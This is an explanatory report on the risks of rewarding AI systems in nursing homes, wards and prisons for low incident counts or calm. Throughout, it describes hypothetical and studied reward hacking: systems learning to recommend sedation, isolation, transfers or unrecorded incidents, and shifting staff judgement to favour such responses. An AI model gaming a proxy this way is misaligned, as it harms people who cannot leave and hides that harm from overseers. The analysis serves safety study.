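# Incident Counts, Calm and Compliance as Rewards for AI in Care and Custody

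## Incident counts, calm and compliance as measures of success

Hospitals, care homes, psychiatric wards, prisons and detention centres record unwanted events such as assaults, falls, self-harm, complaints and alarms. An incident measure is a count or rate of these recorded events. Managers, inspectors and governments use incident measures to judge whether a place is safe. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) systems for these places can use the same measures to judge or train their software, but a count can fall without anyone being better off.

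Take an invented nursing-home resident, a woman in her eighties with dementia who can no longer say where it hurts. Every evening two care workers lift her from her chair into bed, her arthritic hip hurts, and she shouts. The staff log an episode of agitation each time, about thirty a month. The following month the log has three entries. Any of these could explain it:

1. A nurse examined her and found the bad hip, and a doctor prescribed pain relief. The cause is gone, or mostly gone.
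2. A doctor prescribed a sedative for the late afternoon. The hip hurts as before, but she is too drowsy to shout.
3. The home moved her to a unit that reports its figures separately, or a new diagnosis put her in a group that the measure leaves out. She still shouts, outside the count.
4. The staff got used to the shouting and stopped writing it down.

An incident count can fall in four ways: the cause is removed, the behaviour is suppressed, the person is removed from the count, or the event is not recorded. This classification is the report's own.

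Suppression here means stopping a behaviour with drugs, confinement, force or fear while its cause remains. It partly overlaps with restrictive practice, which is any intervention that limits a person's movement or freedom, including restraint, seclusion (shutting someone in a room alone) and some uses of medication. Giving medication to control behaviour rather than to treat a medical condition is called chemical restraint. If staff briefly hold someone to stop an assault and then deal with its cause, they have used a restrictive practice but not suppression. Staff can also suppress a behaviour without touching anyone, for example by threatening to stop visits.

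The woman's situation is common. Half of people with dementia in long-term care regularly have pain, according to *Observing and treating pain in people living with dementia*, and it often shows as agitation or aggression. *Generative AI as a bounded elicitation and evidence-synthesis layer for pain assessment* (Saravanan, Lewis and colleagues, 2026) opens with a similar vignette. "Mrs. L", aged 84, resisted bathing and yelled when staff moved her. Staff attributed this to her dementia until an examination pointed to osteoarthritis, and her agitation eased after pain treatment.

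Across a whole population, pain is weakly linked to agitation and aggression. *The relationship between pain and disruptive behaviors* (Ahn and Horgas, 2013) analysed staff assessments of 56,577 Florida nursing-home residents with dementia. Each step up a four-level pain scale went with 17% higher odds of more frequent agitation and 4% higher odds of more aggression. People shout for many reasons, and a one-off snapshot can't establish cause. Controlled trials of pain treatment are a better test. More pain also went with less wandering, so a home that counted wandering might see its figures improve as its residents' pain got worse. The study sensibly excluded comatose residents because they cannot display these behaviours, but if the same scale were used as a target, a comatose resident would get a perfect score.

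Asking the woman whether she is in pain may not show which route she is on. In *Pain Assessment in Nursing Home Residents Living with Dementia*, Resnick, McPherson and colleagues (2026) studied 156 residents of seven Maryland homes, all with pain or pain treatment already on file. Staff who questioned residents found pain in 13%, while researchers who watched the residents during activities such as bathing or walking found signs of it in 27%. Staff had used observation to assess pain in 14 of the 66 residents with the worst cognitive impairment, the group for whom the official guidance expects it.

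### What institutions count, and why

| Measure | Who usually records it | Why an institution wants it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Complaints | Residents, prisoners or relatives make them; managers and regulators log them | Warning of abuse or neglect |
| Alarms | Call bells, door contacts and bed sensors, automatically | Quick response; spotting short-staffed hours |
| Assaults | Ward or wing staff, after the event | Protecting residents and staff |
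| Self-harm | Ward, wing or healthcare staff | Preventing deaths |
| Agitation scores | Nurses, often once a shift | Choosing a treatment and checking it |
| Rule compliance | Staff who note refused care, refused medication or broken rules | Order; making sure treatment reaches people |
| Staff contact time | Rotas, care notes or sensors | Checking that people get attention; controlling cost |

It is reasonable to measure incidents, calm and compliance. In prisons in England and Wales, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Guide to Safety in Custody Statistics* (2025), staff write each incident in a paper observation book on the wing and then enter it in a national reporting system. Officials use the figures to decide where to put staff and how to design cells with fewer places to attach a ligature. Ministers, parliamentary committees and journalists use them to hold prisons to account.

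However, what a low number means depends on the definition. The prison definition of assault leaves out verbal threats and lawful force by staff, so if officers pin a prisoner down before he hits anyone, the assault count stays at zero. *Safety in the Children and Young People Secure Estate* explains that youth custody figures on assault and self-harm come out quarterly, while those on use of force and separation come out once a year. An AI that learned only from the quarterly figures would get no information about the restrictive practices that may have produced them. Measuring compliance in nursing homes has a similar problem. The aggression scale that Ahn and Horgas used adds up four items, one of which is resisting care, so a resident who pushes a washcloth away because her shoulder hurts scores as more aggressive. There isn't even agreement on whether more staff contact time is better,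 since an inspector may want more of it and an accountant less.

The fourth route is common in human institutions, even without AI. American nursing homes report serious falls to the federal government, which publishes the rates so that families can compare homes. A federal audit, HHS OIG's *Nursing Homes Failed To Report 43 Percent of Falls With Major Injury*, found that the homes with the lowest published fall rates were the least likely to have reported the falls that auditors checked. A separate analysis of 98,669 hospital stays after such falls, *Underreporting of Quality Measures and Associated Facility Characteristics and Racial Disparities*, found that homes had reported 60% of the falls, close to the audit's 57%.

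Dishonesty explains only part of this. Khan, Sooriyakumaran and colleagues (2021), in *Tracking agitation in people living with dementia in a care environment*, point out that some episodes of agitation go unseen because of staff shortages. *Making Neglect Invisible*, a study of Norwegian nursing homes, includes a research review that adds lack of time, loyalty to colleagues and fear of blame. Staff are more likely to leave out minor incidents. In *Frequency and severity of aggressive incidents in acute psychiatric wards in Switzerland*, researchers compared a sample of shift reports with incident forms and estimated that staff had left about 30% of mild incidents off the forms and none of the severe ones. But inspectors from the Care Quality Commission (CQC), which regulates care services in England, also found services where staff had instructions not to report incidents, according to CQC's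 *COVID-19 Insight 12*.

Pressure on a measure can also raise the count. When prisons in England and Wales gained a performance indicator for serious assaults in 2003/04, reporting of all assaults improved, according to the Ministry of Justice. A rise may therefore reflect better recording, and a fall needs checking against a second source. *Safety in Custody Statistics, England and Wales* (2026) reports 812 self-harm incidents per 1,000 prisoners in the year to March 2026, down 10%. Self-inflicted deaths, which are very hard to leave unrecorded, fell from 87 to 71 over a slightly later twelve months. That is some reason to think the drop in self-harm isn't only under-recording, although the numbers of deaths are small. It doesn't show whether prisoners were less desperate or more closely confined.

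### Reward, policy and proxy

When software learns from numbers like these, training adjusts its policy to increase a number called the reward. A policy is the rule, learned or written, by which the software chooses an action in each situation. "If the resident is restless after five o'clock, suggest a walk" is a policy, though a learned policy is usually a large set of numerical settings that nobody can read as a sentence.

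The reward in a care home would nearly always be a proxy, something measurable that stands in for what matters. Recorded incidents, for example, stand in for safety and wellbeing. Under Goodhart's law, a measure tends to stop tracking its purpose once people or systems gain from changing it. A quiet evening is fair evidence that a resident is comfortable, but it becomes weaker evidence once quiet evenings are rewarded, because there is then a reason to produce quiet whether or not the resident is comfortable.

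Continual learning means updating a system after deployment from the data and feedback its use produces. Developers of most reward-trained systems instead freeze them before release. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026) argue in *Position* that the field should stop doing this wherever a reward signal remains available in use. Continual learning need not change the model itself. In the experiments of *Learning on the Job* (2026), the underlying language models stay fixed, and the system learns through a memory of past cases. It receives no ground truth while it works, only feedback after each task. The weakest form of that feedback corresponds to a customer confirming that a problem is solved, a reviewer signing off the work or an automatic check passing, and "no incident overnight" would be such a check.

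### The learning loop

Suppose the woman's nursing home installs a system that reads the care notes each afternoon and advises staff about residents likely to become agitated. For her, it can suggest either a pain assessment or the sedative she is already prescribed as needed.

On the first evening the system suggests the sedative. A care worker gives it, the woman dozes, and nobody writes an incident entry. The system counts the empty log as success and ranks that advice higher. On another evening it suggests a pain assessment. The nurse who could do one is off until Thursday, the first dose is too low, and staff write five more entries before the hip pain is under control. If the system scores its advice by the next 24 hours, it learns to rate pain assessments as failures. After some months it suggests sedatives early and often. Nobody asked it to sedate people, and it can learn this without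 understanding what a sedative is, because suggesting one leads to an empty log sooner than the alternative does.

The loop has four steps: the system acts or advises, staff respond, an event is or isn't recorded, and the record updates the system. Routes two, three and four can enter at the second or third step, and the update is the same as for route one.

*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar loop in intensive care. In an illustrative case, a model gives certain transplant patients with lung failure a 9% chance of survival. Doctors reserve an artificial-lung machine for patients above 10%, so these patients go without it and die. After it is retrained on those deaths, the model predicts 0%. The paper also describes the reverse, where a warning prompts treatment that works, the predicted crisis never comes,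 and the warning looks like a false alarm in the data. In the nursing home, the same effect would count against the system's best advice.

Sedation changes the evidence as well as the outcome. Saravanan and colleagues warn that sedating drugs can alter speech, facial expression and movement. Staff rely on these signs to recognise pain in someone who can't report it, so later data would then contain less evidence that the woman ever had a painful hip. Checking the system's accuracy won't necessarily reveal the damage, because a prediction model can keep performing well after deployment while its use harms patients. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* describes mathematically when this happens.

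### Three ways a measure can reach a system

The most direct way to use incident counts as a measure of success is to write them into the reward. Verhoef and Lu (2023), in *Using Reinforcement Learning to Optimize Responses in Care Processes*, did this in an experiment on past records to learn which staff response to aggression works best. The records covered 21,384 aggression incidents that staff had reported among 1,115 people with intellectual impairments in Dutch residential care. The reward is +1 if the records show no further incident by the same client within nine days, and −4 if the next incident is physical aggression against a person. It also subtracts 2 for seclusion or holding someone by force, 1 for sending them to another room, and nothing for talking.

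These reward values strongly affect which action scores higher. Suppose we look only one step ahead, and the only possible outcomes are another assault or nine quiet days. Talking then earns 1 − 5*p*, where *p* is the chance of another assault after talking, and seclusion earns −1 − 5*q*, where *q* is the chance after seclusion. Seclusion scores higher only if it lowers the chance of another assault by more than 40 percentage points compared with talking. Without the −2 for seclusion, any reduction would be enough.

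The learned policies were mild. They mostly recommended talking to the client or taking no measure, much as staff already did, and on the full data they scored slightly worse than the staff's most frequent responses (average rewards of −1.127 and −1.168 against −1.105). So this experiment gives no example of a system learning to suppress, but its design could still reward suppression. Nine days without an entry earn +1 whether the client was content, sedated, away in hospital or simply unrecorded. Medication isn't among the responses in the log, so a sedative given alongside a talk would incur no penalty, and the talk would be credited with the result. Verhoef and Lu also dropped "preventive measures started" from the available actions because it was rare and ambiguous, though it may have been the action closest to removing a cause.

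Designers can write rewards that require more than a quiet person. *Causal Reinforcement Learning based Agent-Patient Interaction with Clinical Domain Knowledge* (2025) presents a design for a robot that leads people with dementia through conversations about their past. Its reward depends on the person's verbal responses as well as their mood and confusion, so the robot gains little if the person is drowsy. In *Integrating Reinforcement Learning and AI Agents for Adaptive Robotic Interaction and Assistance* (2025), the robot loses 5 points when the person is in a negative mood and loses more points if it gives more help than the person needed.

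An AI system can also be rewarded for calm through staff approval, even if its code contains no incident count. The system learns from whether staff accept its suggestions, and staff who must answer for the evening's incidents will tend to accept whatever keeps the evening quiet. Training on acceptance is already routine in software. Behdin and colleagues describe Cursor Tab, a commercial product that suggests code to programmers and handles over 400 million requests a day. Releasing a new version and collecting fresh training data from it takes about two hours. After this training, users accepted its suggestions 28% more often. But programmers who accept a bad suggestion have to deal with the broken code themselves, while a care worker who accepts a suggested sedative gives it to someone else.

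In the remaining case, the software does not learn. A provider tries two monitoring products in different homes for six months and renews the contract for the product used in the home with fewer incidents. If that product got its result partly by prompting earlier sedation or by making incidents more tedious to log, the provider has unknowingly selected for that behavior, and so have the developers who copy the product. This process is slow and relies on few data points, so chance plays a large part in any single purchase. Safeguards that cover only training would miss this kind of selection.

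### People who cannot leave

In most markets, customers who dislike a product stop using it, and the developer has to respond to the drop in use. Detained patients and prisoners cannot stop, and frail nursing-home residents barely can. CQC's *Closed cultures* guidance says that services have a higher inherent risk of developing a harmful, inward-looking culture when people cannot leave of their own accord, live far from their communities, or stay for months or years. It adds that people in such places often cannot speak up for themselves.

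Dependence makes this worse. A resident who complains about a night worker will still need that worker to take her to the toilet, and a prisoner who complains about an officer may rely on that officer to unlock his door. The woman with the bad hip can't complain in words, so shouting is the closest she can come to a complaint, and the home records it as agitation.

Regulators want to hear more complaints from services where people are afraid to complain. CQC reports that concerns from the public and from staff who speak up let it act quickly. An AI system rewarded for fewer complaints would work to reduce the number of concerns raised, in services where fear already keeps some people from raising them.

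## What theory predicts when an incomplete measure is optimised

Suppose a ward uses a learning system to choose among four ways for staff to respond to a distressed patient. The welfare column below shows how much better or worse off each response leaves the patient. The numbers are invented, and in a real ward nobody could get the welfare figures from a form.

| Response | Recorded incidents | Change in welfare | Reward = −incidents |
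| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Treat the cause | 4 | +6 | −4 |
| Sedate | 1 | −5 | −1 |
| Isolate | 2 | −4 | −2 |
| Discourage recording | 2 | 0 | −2 |

If the reward is minus the number of incidents, sedation scores highest and treating the cause scores lowest, because treatment takes time to work and the patient has a few more outbursts in the meantime.

The ward manager notices the sedation and subtracts 4 from the reward each time the system uses it. Sedation now scores −5, but isolation and discouraging recording both score −2, which is still better than treatment. A similar penalty on isolation would leave discouraging recording with the highest score. Discouraging recording is the hardest of the three to penalise, because someone would first have to find the unrecorded incidents.

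So the manager tries adding welfare to the reward, which becomes −incidents + *w* × welfare, where *w* is the weight on welfare. Treatment then scores −4 + 6*w*, sedation −1 − 5*w*, isolation −2 − 4*w*, and discouraging recording −2. Sedation scores highest when *w* is below 1/5, discouraging recording when *w* is between 1/5 and 1/3, and treatment only when *w* is above 1/3.

This assumes that someone can measure welfare correctly. If staff think a drowsy patient looks content, they might rate the welfare effect of sedation at +2 instead of −5. Sedation then scores −1 + 2*w*, and treatment scores higher only if *w* exceeds 3/4. If a manager had set *w* at 1/2, well above the old threshold, sedation would again score higher than treatment.

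### Paying people for the part you can measure

Economists studied this problem in human workers first. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, modelled an employer whose worker has several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. The worker finds effort burdensome and divides it among the tasks. Pay is a fixed sum plus a bonus for each unit of measured performance. One of their examples is teaching. A standardised exam measures basic skills but not curiosity or creative thinking, so a teacher paid by exam results has a reason to stop teaching what the exam misses.

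With one measured and one unmeasured task, the best bonus is proportional to

*B*₁ − *B*₂ × (*C*₁₂ / *C*₂₂).

*B*₁ is the value to the employer of a little more effort on the measured task, and *B*₂ is the same for the unmeasured task. The fraction is derived from the worker's cost of effort and shows how much effort leaves the unmeasured task for each unit added to the measured one. Say an extra minute spent preventing recorded incidents is worth 1 to a hospital, an extra minute comforting patients is worth 3, and each minute added to prevention takes half a minute from comfort. The expression is then 1 − 3 × ½ = −½, so a bonus for low incident counts would do more harm than good. Noise in the measure and the worker's dislike of an uncertain income push the best bonus closer to zero.

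The fraction can also be negative. If treating pain both comforts patients and prevents incidents, effort on one task makes the other easier, and the hospital should pay a larger bonus. So whether a target for incidents is harmful depends on facts about the work, which are inputs to the model.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also prove that under some conditions the best bonus is zero, even for a worker who doesn't mind risk. The tasks must draw on the same pool of attention, the employer must be unable to measure one of them, and the job must be worthless if the worker neglects that task. The worker must also be willing to do a certain amount of work without a bonus. On a flat wage, this worker puts in a comfortable number of hours and doesn't care how they are split between the tasks, so the employer can ask for a sensible split. Any bonus on the measured task moves all the worker's effort to it.

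There is some evidence that employers behave this way, though it comes from electronics sales, not care. Holmstrom and Milgrom cite research on why electronic component makers employed their own sales staff in some districts and used independent representatives in others. Difficulty in measuring what each salesperson sold was the best predictor of an in-house sales force.

Weak incentives don't work the same way on AI as on people. In most versions of the model, a nurse with a smaller bonus shifts less of her effort towards what is measured. But if the manager divides every reward in the ward table by ten, sedation still ranks first. A system trained only on reward also has nothing like the nurse's willingness to comfort patients unpaid. A closer equivalent to a weak incentive is a limit on how far the system may depart from what staff already do, or on which responses it may choose. Holmstrom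 and Milgrom similarly conclude that when an employer can't measure a worker's performance well, restricting what the worker may do can replace bonuses.

### Rewards that leave things out

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares rewards to contracts, which rarely cover every circumstance. Designers may leave something out of a reward because they haven't thought of it, have no workable way to include it, or reasonably prefer to wait until they know more.

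In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) analyse the harm an AI system can cause when its reward omits some of what people value. In their model, the world has several attributes and people want more of each, but the reward includes only some of them. The attributes compete for limited resources, and each has a floor below which it cannot fall. The system keeps changing the world to raise its reward.

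If this process settles, every omitted attribute ends up at its floor. If one were still above its floor, the system could reduce it slightly, use the freed resources to raise an attribute the reward includes, and score higher, so the process would not have settled. This need not be disastrous if the floor is tolerable, but the paper's main theorem shows that overall value eventually falls below any given level, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough and that pushing the world too far in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or bad. Diminishing returns, where each further unit of something adds less value for the resources it uses, are one way to meet the second condition.

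Their example is a content recommender with four attributes. The total value is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. Suppose the same arithmetic applies to a ward where staff time has to produce calm, punctual medication, company and freedom from pain, but the reward counts only calm and punctuality. Those two start at 1 each, while company and freedom from pain start at 7 each, for a total of 16. As the system shifts effort towards calm and punctuality, the total rises to 20, with all four at 5. The reward can still increase, so the system continues until calm and punctuality reach about 7.1 and the other two reach zero. The total is then about 14.1, lower than at the start.

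Two changes to the model remove this result. In one, the system raises the measured attributes while holding all the omitted ones constant, which is hard when nobody has a full list of them. In the other, a person watches the whole state of the world and keeps replacing the reward with one that includes whatever currently matters most. This works if the system doesn't waste resources and changes things slowly enough for the person to keep up. Continual learning alone doesn't provide that protection, because a system can update its policy every night and still use the same incomplete reward.

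### Hackable proxies

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that attributes compete for resources. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, drop that assumption and ask when raising a proxy could lower the true reward. They call a proxy hackable if, for some pair of policies, one scores higher on the proxy and the other scores higher on the true reward. In the ward table, the proxy is the negative of the incident count and the true reward is welfare. They rank five of the six pairs of responses in opposite orders. The sixth pair, isolation and discouraging recording, ties on incidents.

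An incomplete proxy isn't always hackable. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A reward for cleaning only the attic and bedroom isn't hackable, because no set of rooms with a higher reward is worth less to the owner. A reward for the attic alone is hackable, because the robot would score higher for cleaning the attic than for cleaning the other two rooms, which are worth more together. Roughly, the designer can leave things out if their combined value is less than that of any single thing included. I don't expect many care settings to meet that condition.

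 Freedom from pain alone can outweigh a quiet evening.

Skalse and colleagues prove that any finite list of policies allows some useful, unhackable proxy, as long as at least two of the policies behave differently. If the system may also choose among its responses at random, with any probabilities, no such proxy exists, because every unhackable proxy either ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does or gives them all the same score.

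For example, suppose the ward's system can only leave the patient alone (8 incidents, welfare 0), suggest a walk (5, +1) or treat the cause (4, +6). Ranking these options by fewest incidents or by highest welfare gives the same order. If the system can also toss a coin each evening between treatment and leaving the patient alone, that option averages 6 incidents and +3 welfare. A walk has fewer incidents than the coin toss but lower welfare, so the proxy is now hackable. The response with the fewest incidents is still treatment, and a system that found it would do no harm. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that hackability in this sense is a very strict test.

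*Correlated Proxies* (2024) offers a definition more relevant to a hospital. It starts from a base policy, such as current human practice, under which the proxy and the true reward are correlated. The proxy is hackable if the policy that maximises it does worse on the true reward than the base policy does. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) notes that this definition is less strict than the earlier one.

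On a ward where staff nearly always either treat the cause or leave the patient alone, past records would link fewer incidents to better welfare, so the incident count would look like a sound proxy. A system rewarded for lowering the count and free to sedate patients could still leave them worse off than current practice does. The correlation comes from the responses staff have been using, so it is much weaker evidence about responses they have rarely tried, such as sedation.

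### How stronger optimisation turns a tolerable proxy harmful

Imagine the same ward over a year. At first staff leave the patient alone, and there are 8 incidents a month. The system soon finds treatment, which cuts incidents to 4 and raises welfare by 6. A manager who checked then would conclude that the measure works. After more searching, the system finds isolation, which cuts incidents to 2, and then sedation, which cuts them to 1. The reward improves at every step, but welfare goes from 0 to +6, then to −4, then to −5.

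Experiments with AI systems have produced similar curves. Skalse and colleagues describe earlier work in which the proxy and the true reward rose together until the true reward suddenly collapsed while the proxy kept rising. In one set of experiments, researchers built proxies by hand for nine settings, and optimising them led to reward hacking in five. The tasks were artificial and the proxies were chosen for the purpose, so five out of nine isn't an estimate of how often reward hacking occurs in practice.

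El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which optimising the measure further becomes useless, from a strong form, in which it becomes harmful. They prove that which form applies depends on the tail of the distribution of the gap between the measure and the goal, meaning how likely very large gaps are. If the quietest patients were only ever slightly less comfortable than they looked, trying to make patients quieter would only waste effort. Heavy sedation makes very large gaps possible, because a patient can be completely quiet while in severe pain.

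Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, sort such failures into four types. Three of them help here because they call for different responses:

- **Regressional:** choosing the best score also selects for luck. The six-month product comparison in the previous section is an example, and more data would help.
- **Extremal:** optimisation moves into a region where the old relationship no longer holds, as when a calm patient becomes a sedated one. More data from ordinary evenings would not help much.
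- **Adversarial:** someone with different goals works on the measure. Staff who leave incidents off the forms to protect their ward are an example, and finding them requires another source of information.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) considers the extremal type harder to anticipate than the regressional one, because behaviour can change sharply with little warning as optimisation gets stronger. A successful pilot therefore gives little reassurance about a more capable version of the same system.

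Rewarding calm because it is useful for something else carries a related danger. A calm patient is easier to examine, and an examination may lead to treatment. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses a simple model with an ordinary state worth 0, an intermediate state worth −1 and a final goal worth a large amount *M*. If the designer mistakenly gives the intermediate state a reward of *M*/20, the policy with the highest average reward stays there permanently, because reaching the goal means spending a very long time in the ordinary state afterwards. The equivalent on a ward would be a system that keeps patients calm enough to examine but never examines them.

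### Changing the people or records behind the reward

The discussion so far has assumed that the ward's patients and staff stay the same while the system learns. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, studied systems that change the source of their own data. A news recommender judged on how well it predicts clicks can score better by improving its predictions or by driving away readers who are hard to predict. A ward system could similarly take the third route to a lower incident count by recommending transfers for the patients with the most incidents.

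A system can have an incentive like this without acting on it. Krueger and colleagues call the incentive hidden when the learning method gives the system no way to learn it, for instance because each decision earns credit only for its immediate result. They tested this in a toy problem in which a system predicts two random numbers that each average zero. The correct prediction is zero for both, but predicting more than 0.5 for one makes the other easier to predict next time. Ordinary training produced the intended behaviour. The researchers then added an outer loop that trained many copies side by side and regularly replaced the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best. This could lead to high rates of the unwanted behaviour, even though the measure of success was the same.

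They also tried moving the learners between environments, so that none stayed in one long enough to benefit from changing it. This worked in the toy problems but not in a simulated news recommender.

A care provider that compares products every six months and keeps the one with the fewest incidents is running something like that outer loop. Software that learns only from the same evening's incidents is not rewarded for a transfer that will lower next month's count. But because the provider compares six-month totals, it could end up selecting software that happens to recommend more transfers. This is an analogy, since Krueger and colleagues did not study hospitals or purchasing.

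A system can also change how people judge its results. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, model this by letting the reward depend on a person's cognitive state, which includes their preferences, beliefs and emotions. In their example, Bob dislikes conspiracy theories, so the system loses 100 points when it shows him one. Seeing it also makes him like them, and the system then gains 100 points for each further one. If the system counts Bob's rating at each moment and plans more than two steps ahead, its best policy is always to change his preferences in this way.

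On the ward, the staff's judgement could be what shifts. Suppose *w* = 1/2 in the reward, and staff at first rate the welfare effect of sedation correctly at −5 but, after ten evenings, get used to drowsy patients and rate it at +2, though the drug is as harmful as before. Treatment scores −1 every evening. Sedation scores −3.5 for the first ten evenings and 0 after that, so it falls 25 points behind, then gains 1 point an evening and draws level after evening 35. A system would choose treatment if judged on a month's total, but sedation if judged on three months'.

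Carroll and colleagues prove a more general version for a simple class of problems, in which a person can switch from one way of judging to another but can't switch back. If the long-run average reward is higher after the change than it could be without the change, a system that looks far enough ahead has an incentive to cause it. In experiments covered later in the report, language models trained on user feedback learned to target susceptible users.

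Looking only a short way ahead doesn't reliably prevent harmful influence, because some of it raises the reward immediately and does its damage later. Carroll and colleagues give the example of clickbait, which gets a click now but erodes trust over time. The nursing-home system in the previous section had the same problem when it judged its advice by what happened in the next 24 hours.

It is also hard to decide whose judgement should count. Carroll and colleagues compare eight options, including the person's view at each moment, at the start and at the end. Every option either risks unwanted influence or can be so cautious that it only allows doing nothing. Using the starting view, for example, can lock someone into preferences they would otherwise have outgrown.

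One of their stricter options accepts a policy only if it is at least as good as doing nothing by every standard the person could come to hold. Applied to the staff's welfare ratings on the ward, this rule gives a sensible answer. It accepts treatment, assuming staff rate it at +6 throughout, and rejects sedation, because staff rated it at −5 before they got used to it. But the rule would not reject sedation if staff had been used to it from the beginning and nobody's judgement included the −5.

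### Where the results stop

These results show that harm is possible, or in some models certain, under particular assumptions, but they don't show how probable it is. Skalse and colleagues wrote in 2022 that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking" and that, with some care, developers had usually been able to avoid reward hacking in practice. How often a ward system would find sedation as a way to raise its reward depends on what it can do, how hard it searches, how staff respond and how quickly someone notices.

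The assumptions can also fail in ways that make outcomes on a ward better than the theory predicts. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that measured and omitted things compete for resources, but good pain relief can improve both the incident count and the patient's welfare. They also assume that the omitted things can fall a long way. If a ward guarantees pain checks and time with other people whatever its incident figures, the system can sacrifice less of the patient's welfare to improve the count.

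An incomplete proxy is harmless if the harmful actions are unavailable. If a system can only leave the patient alone, suggest a walk or treat the cause, the action that leads to the fewest incidents also leads to the highest welfare, so the reward doesn't need to include welfare. Verhoef and Lu's system learned to recommend talking and other mild responses partly because medication was not one of its options.

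However, an action is only unavailable to a system if nobody can take it on the system's behalf. A system that can only warn staff that a patient is likely to become agitated cannot sedate anyone itself. But if staff respond to some warnings with an as-needed sedative and to others with a walk, and the sedated patients have fewer incident entries, the system can learn to send warnings when staff are most likely to sedate.

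## Statistical studies of nursing-home and hospital targets

If a system might lower an incident count by sedating people, an obvious remedy is to count the sedation too. The United States has tried this with nursing homes since 2012, when the federal government began publishing the share of each home's residents who take antipsychotics, drugs for disorders such as schizophrenia that can also sedate. Officials wanted homes to stop using them as chemical restraints on people with dementia. Homes cut back, but some kept the drugs and changed the residents' diagnoses instead. All of this evidence comes from human institutions, not AI systems.

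### What the antipsychotic measure counts

The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which oversees the country's nearly 16,000 nursing homes, calculates the measure. Until January 2026, it was the share of long-stay residents, meaning people who had been in the home for at least 101 days, who had received an antipsychotic in the seven days before an assessment. The calculation left out residents whose assessment recorded schizophrenia, Huntington's disease or Tourette's syndrome, because CMS treats the drugs as appropriate for these conditions and doesn't want to penalise homes that care for people who have them.

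Homes report the figures themselves on a standard assessment form called the Minimum Data Set. According to the HHS Office of Inspector General's *Long-Term Trends of Psychotropic Drug Use in Nursing Homes* (2022), the exclusion applied even if nothing else in a resident's records supported the diagnosis. In 2015 CMS added the antipsychotic measure to its five-star rating, which families use to compare homes. The rating also covers inspections, staffing and several other quality measures.

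CMS had good reason to want fewer antipsychotic prescriptions in nursing homes. Elderly people with dementia and disturbed behaviour who took newer antipsychotics died 1.6 to 1.7 times as often as those on a placebo, according to a government drug warning cited in Acumen's *Refinement of the Nursing Home (NH) Antipsychotic Medication Measures* (2023).

Staff can misuse the exclusion by adding false schizophrenia diagnoses to residents' records. In a hypothetical home with 100 long-stay residents, 30 of whom take antipsychotics, staff add a false diagnosis to the records of 20 of the 30.

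| | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Residents taking antipsychotics | 30 | 30 |
| Residents excluded from the measure | 0 | 20 |
| Fraction that CMS calculates | 30 of 100 | 10 of 80 |
| Published rate | 30% | 12.5% |

The published rate falls by more than half, although no resident has stopped taking an antipsychotic. This is the third way to lower a count, removing people from it, and here it defeats a measure officials designed to prevent suppression. Staff can also leave a drug off the form, or a doctor can switch the resident to a sedating drug that isn't an antipsychotic.

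### Diagnoses rose after publication began

Winter, Kerns and colleagues (2021) report in *Unreported Antipsychotic Use Increasing in Nursing Homes* that measured antipsychotic use fell by 27% over the measure's first four years, while claims for the excluded conditions rose by 18.3%. In their analysis of insurance claims for long-stay residents in Virginia, 29% of the antipsychotics prescribed in 2016 went to residents with an excluded condition. That share was 32% higher than in 2011, which implies a share of about 22% in 2011.

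The Virginia figure is weaker evidence of relabelling than it looks. If there were 100 antipsychotic users in 2011, 22 would be excluded from the measure and 78 counted. If use among the 78 really fell by 27%, 57 users would remain, and the same 22 excluded people would make up 28% of all users. The excluded share would therefore rise almost to 29% without any new diagnoses. An 18.3% rise in exclusions would add about four people to the 22, while the number counted would fall by 21. This calculation is rough because it mixes national and Virginian figures, but it suggests that relabelling explains a minority of the measured fall.

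In a 2022 report, the inspector general of the US health department compared nursing homes' own forms with claims to Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people. The report counted residents aged 65 or over whose form recorded schizophrenia but who had no claim mentioning it in that year or the year before. There were 6,465 in 2015 and 19,009 in 2019, an increase of 194%, while the number of residents with any schizophrenia record rose by 35%. More than three-quarters of the 19,009 had a claim for an antipsychotic. In 99 homes, these unsupported records covered at least a fifth of residents. One home with a five-star rating reported 36 residents with schizophrenia, but only three had a matching claim.

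A missing claim doesn't prove that a diagnosis is false, and estimates of how many schizophrenia records lack a matching claim vary widely. Chen and Grabowski (2023), in *Nursing homes underreport antipsychotic use but overreport diagnoses qualifying for appropriate use*, examined a random 20% sample of Medicare members in 2018 and 2019 and found no matching claim for 45% of schizophrenia records. The inspector general's figure was nearly a third for 2018, and that of Acumen, a CMS contractor, was around 10% for 2021. Part of the difference may come from which claims each analysis used. Chen and Grabowski included people in private Medicare plans, whose records can be incomplete, whereas Acumen used traditional Medicare claims. Because the level depends heavily on method, the inspector general's trend is more informative, although the number of unsupported records would also grow if more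 residents joined plans with incomplete records.

Chen and Grabowski also checked the numerator and found that homes reported antipsychotic use in only 88% of the cases where Medicare had paid for the drug. This underreporting, like the other error, makes a home look better.

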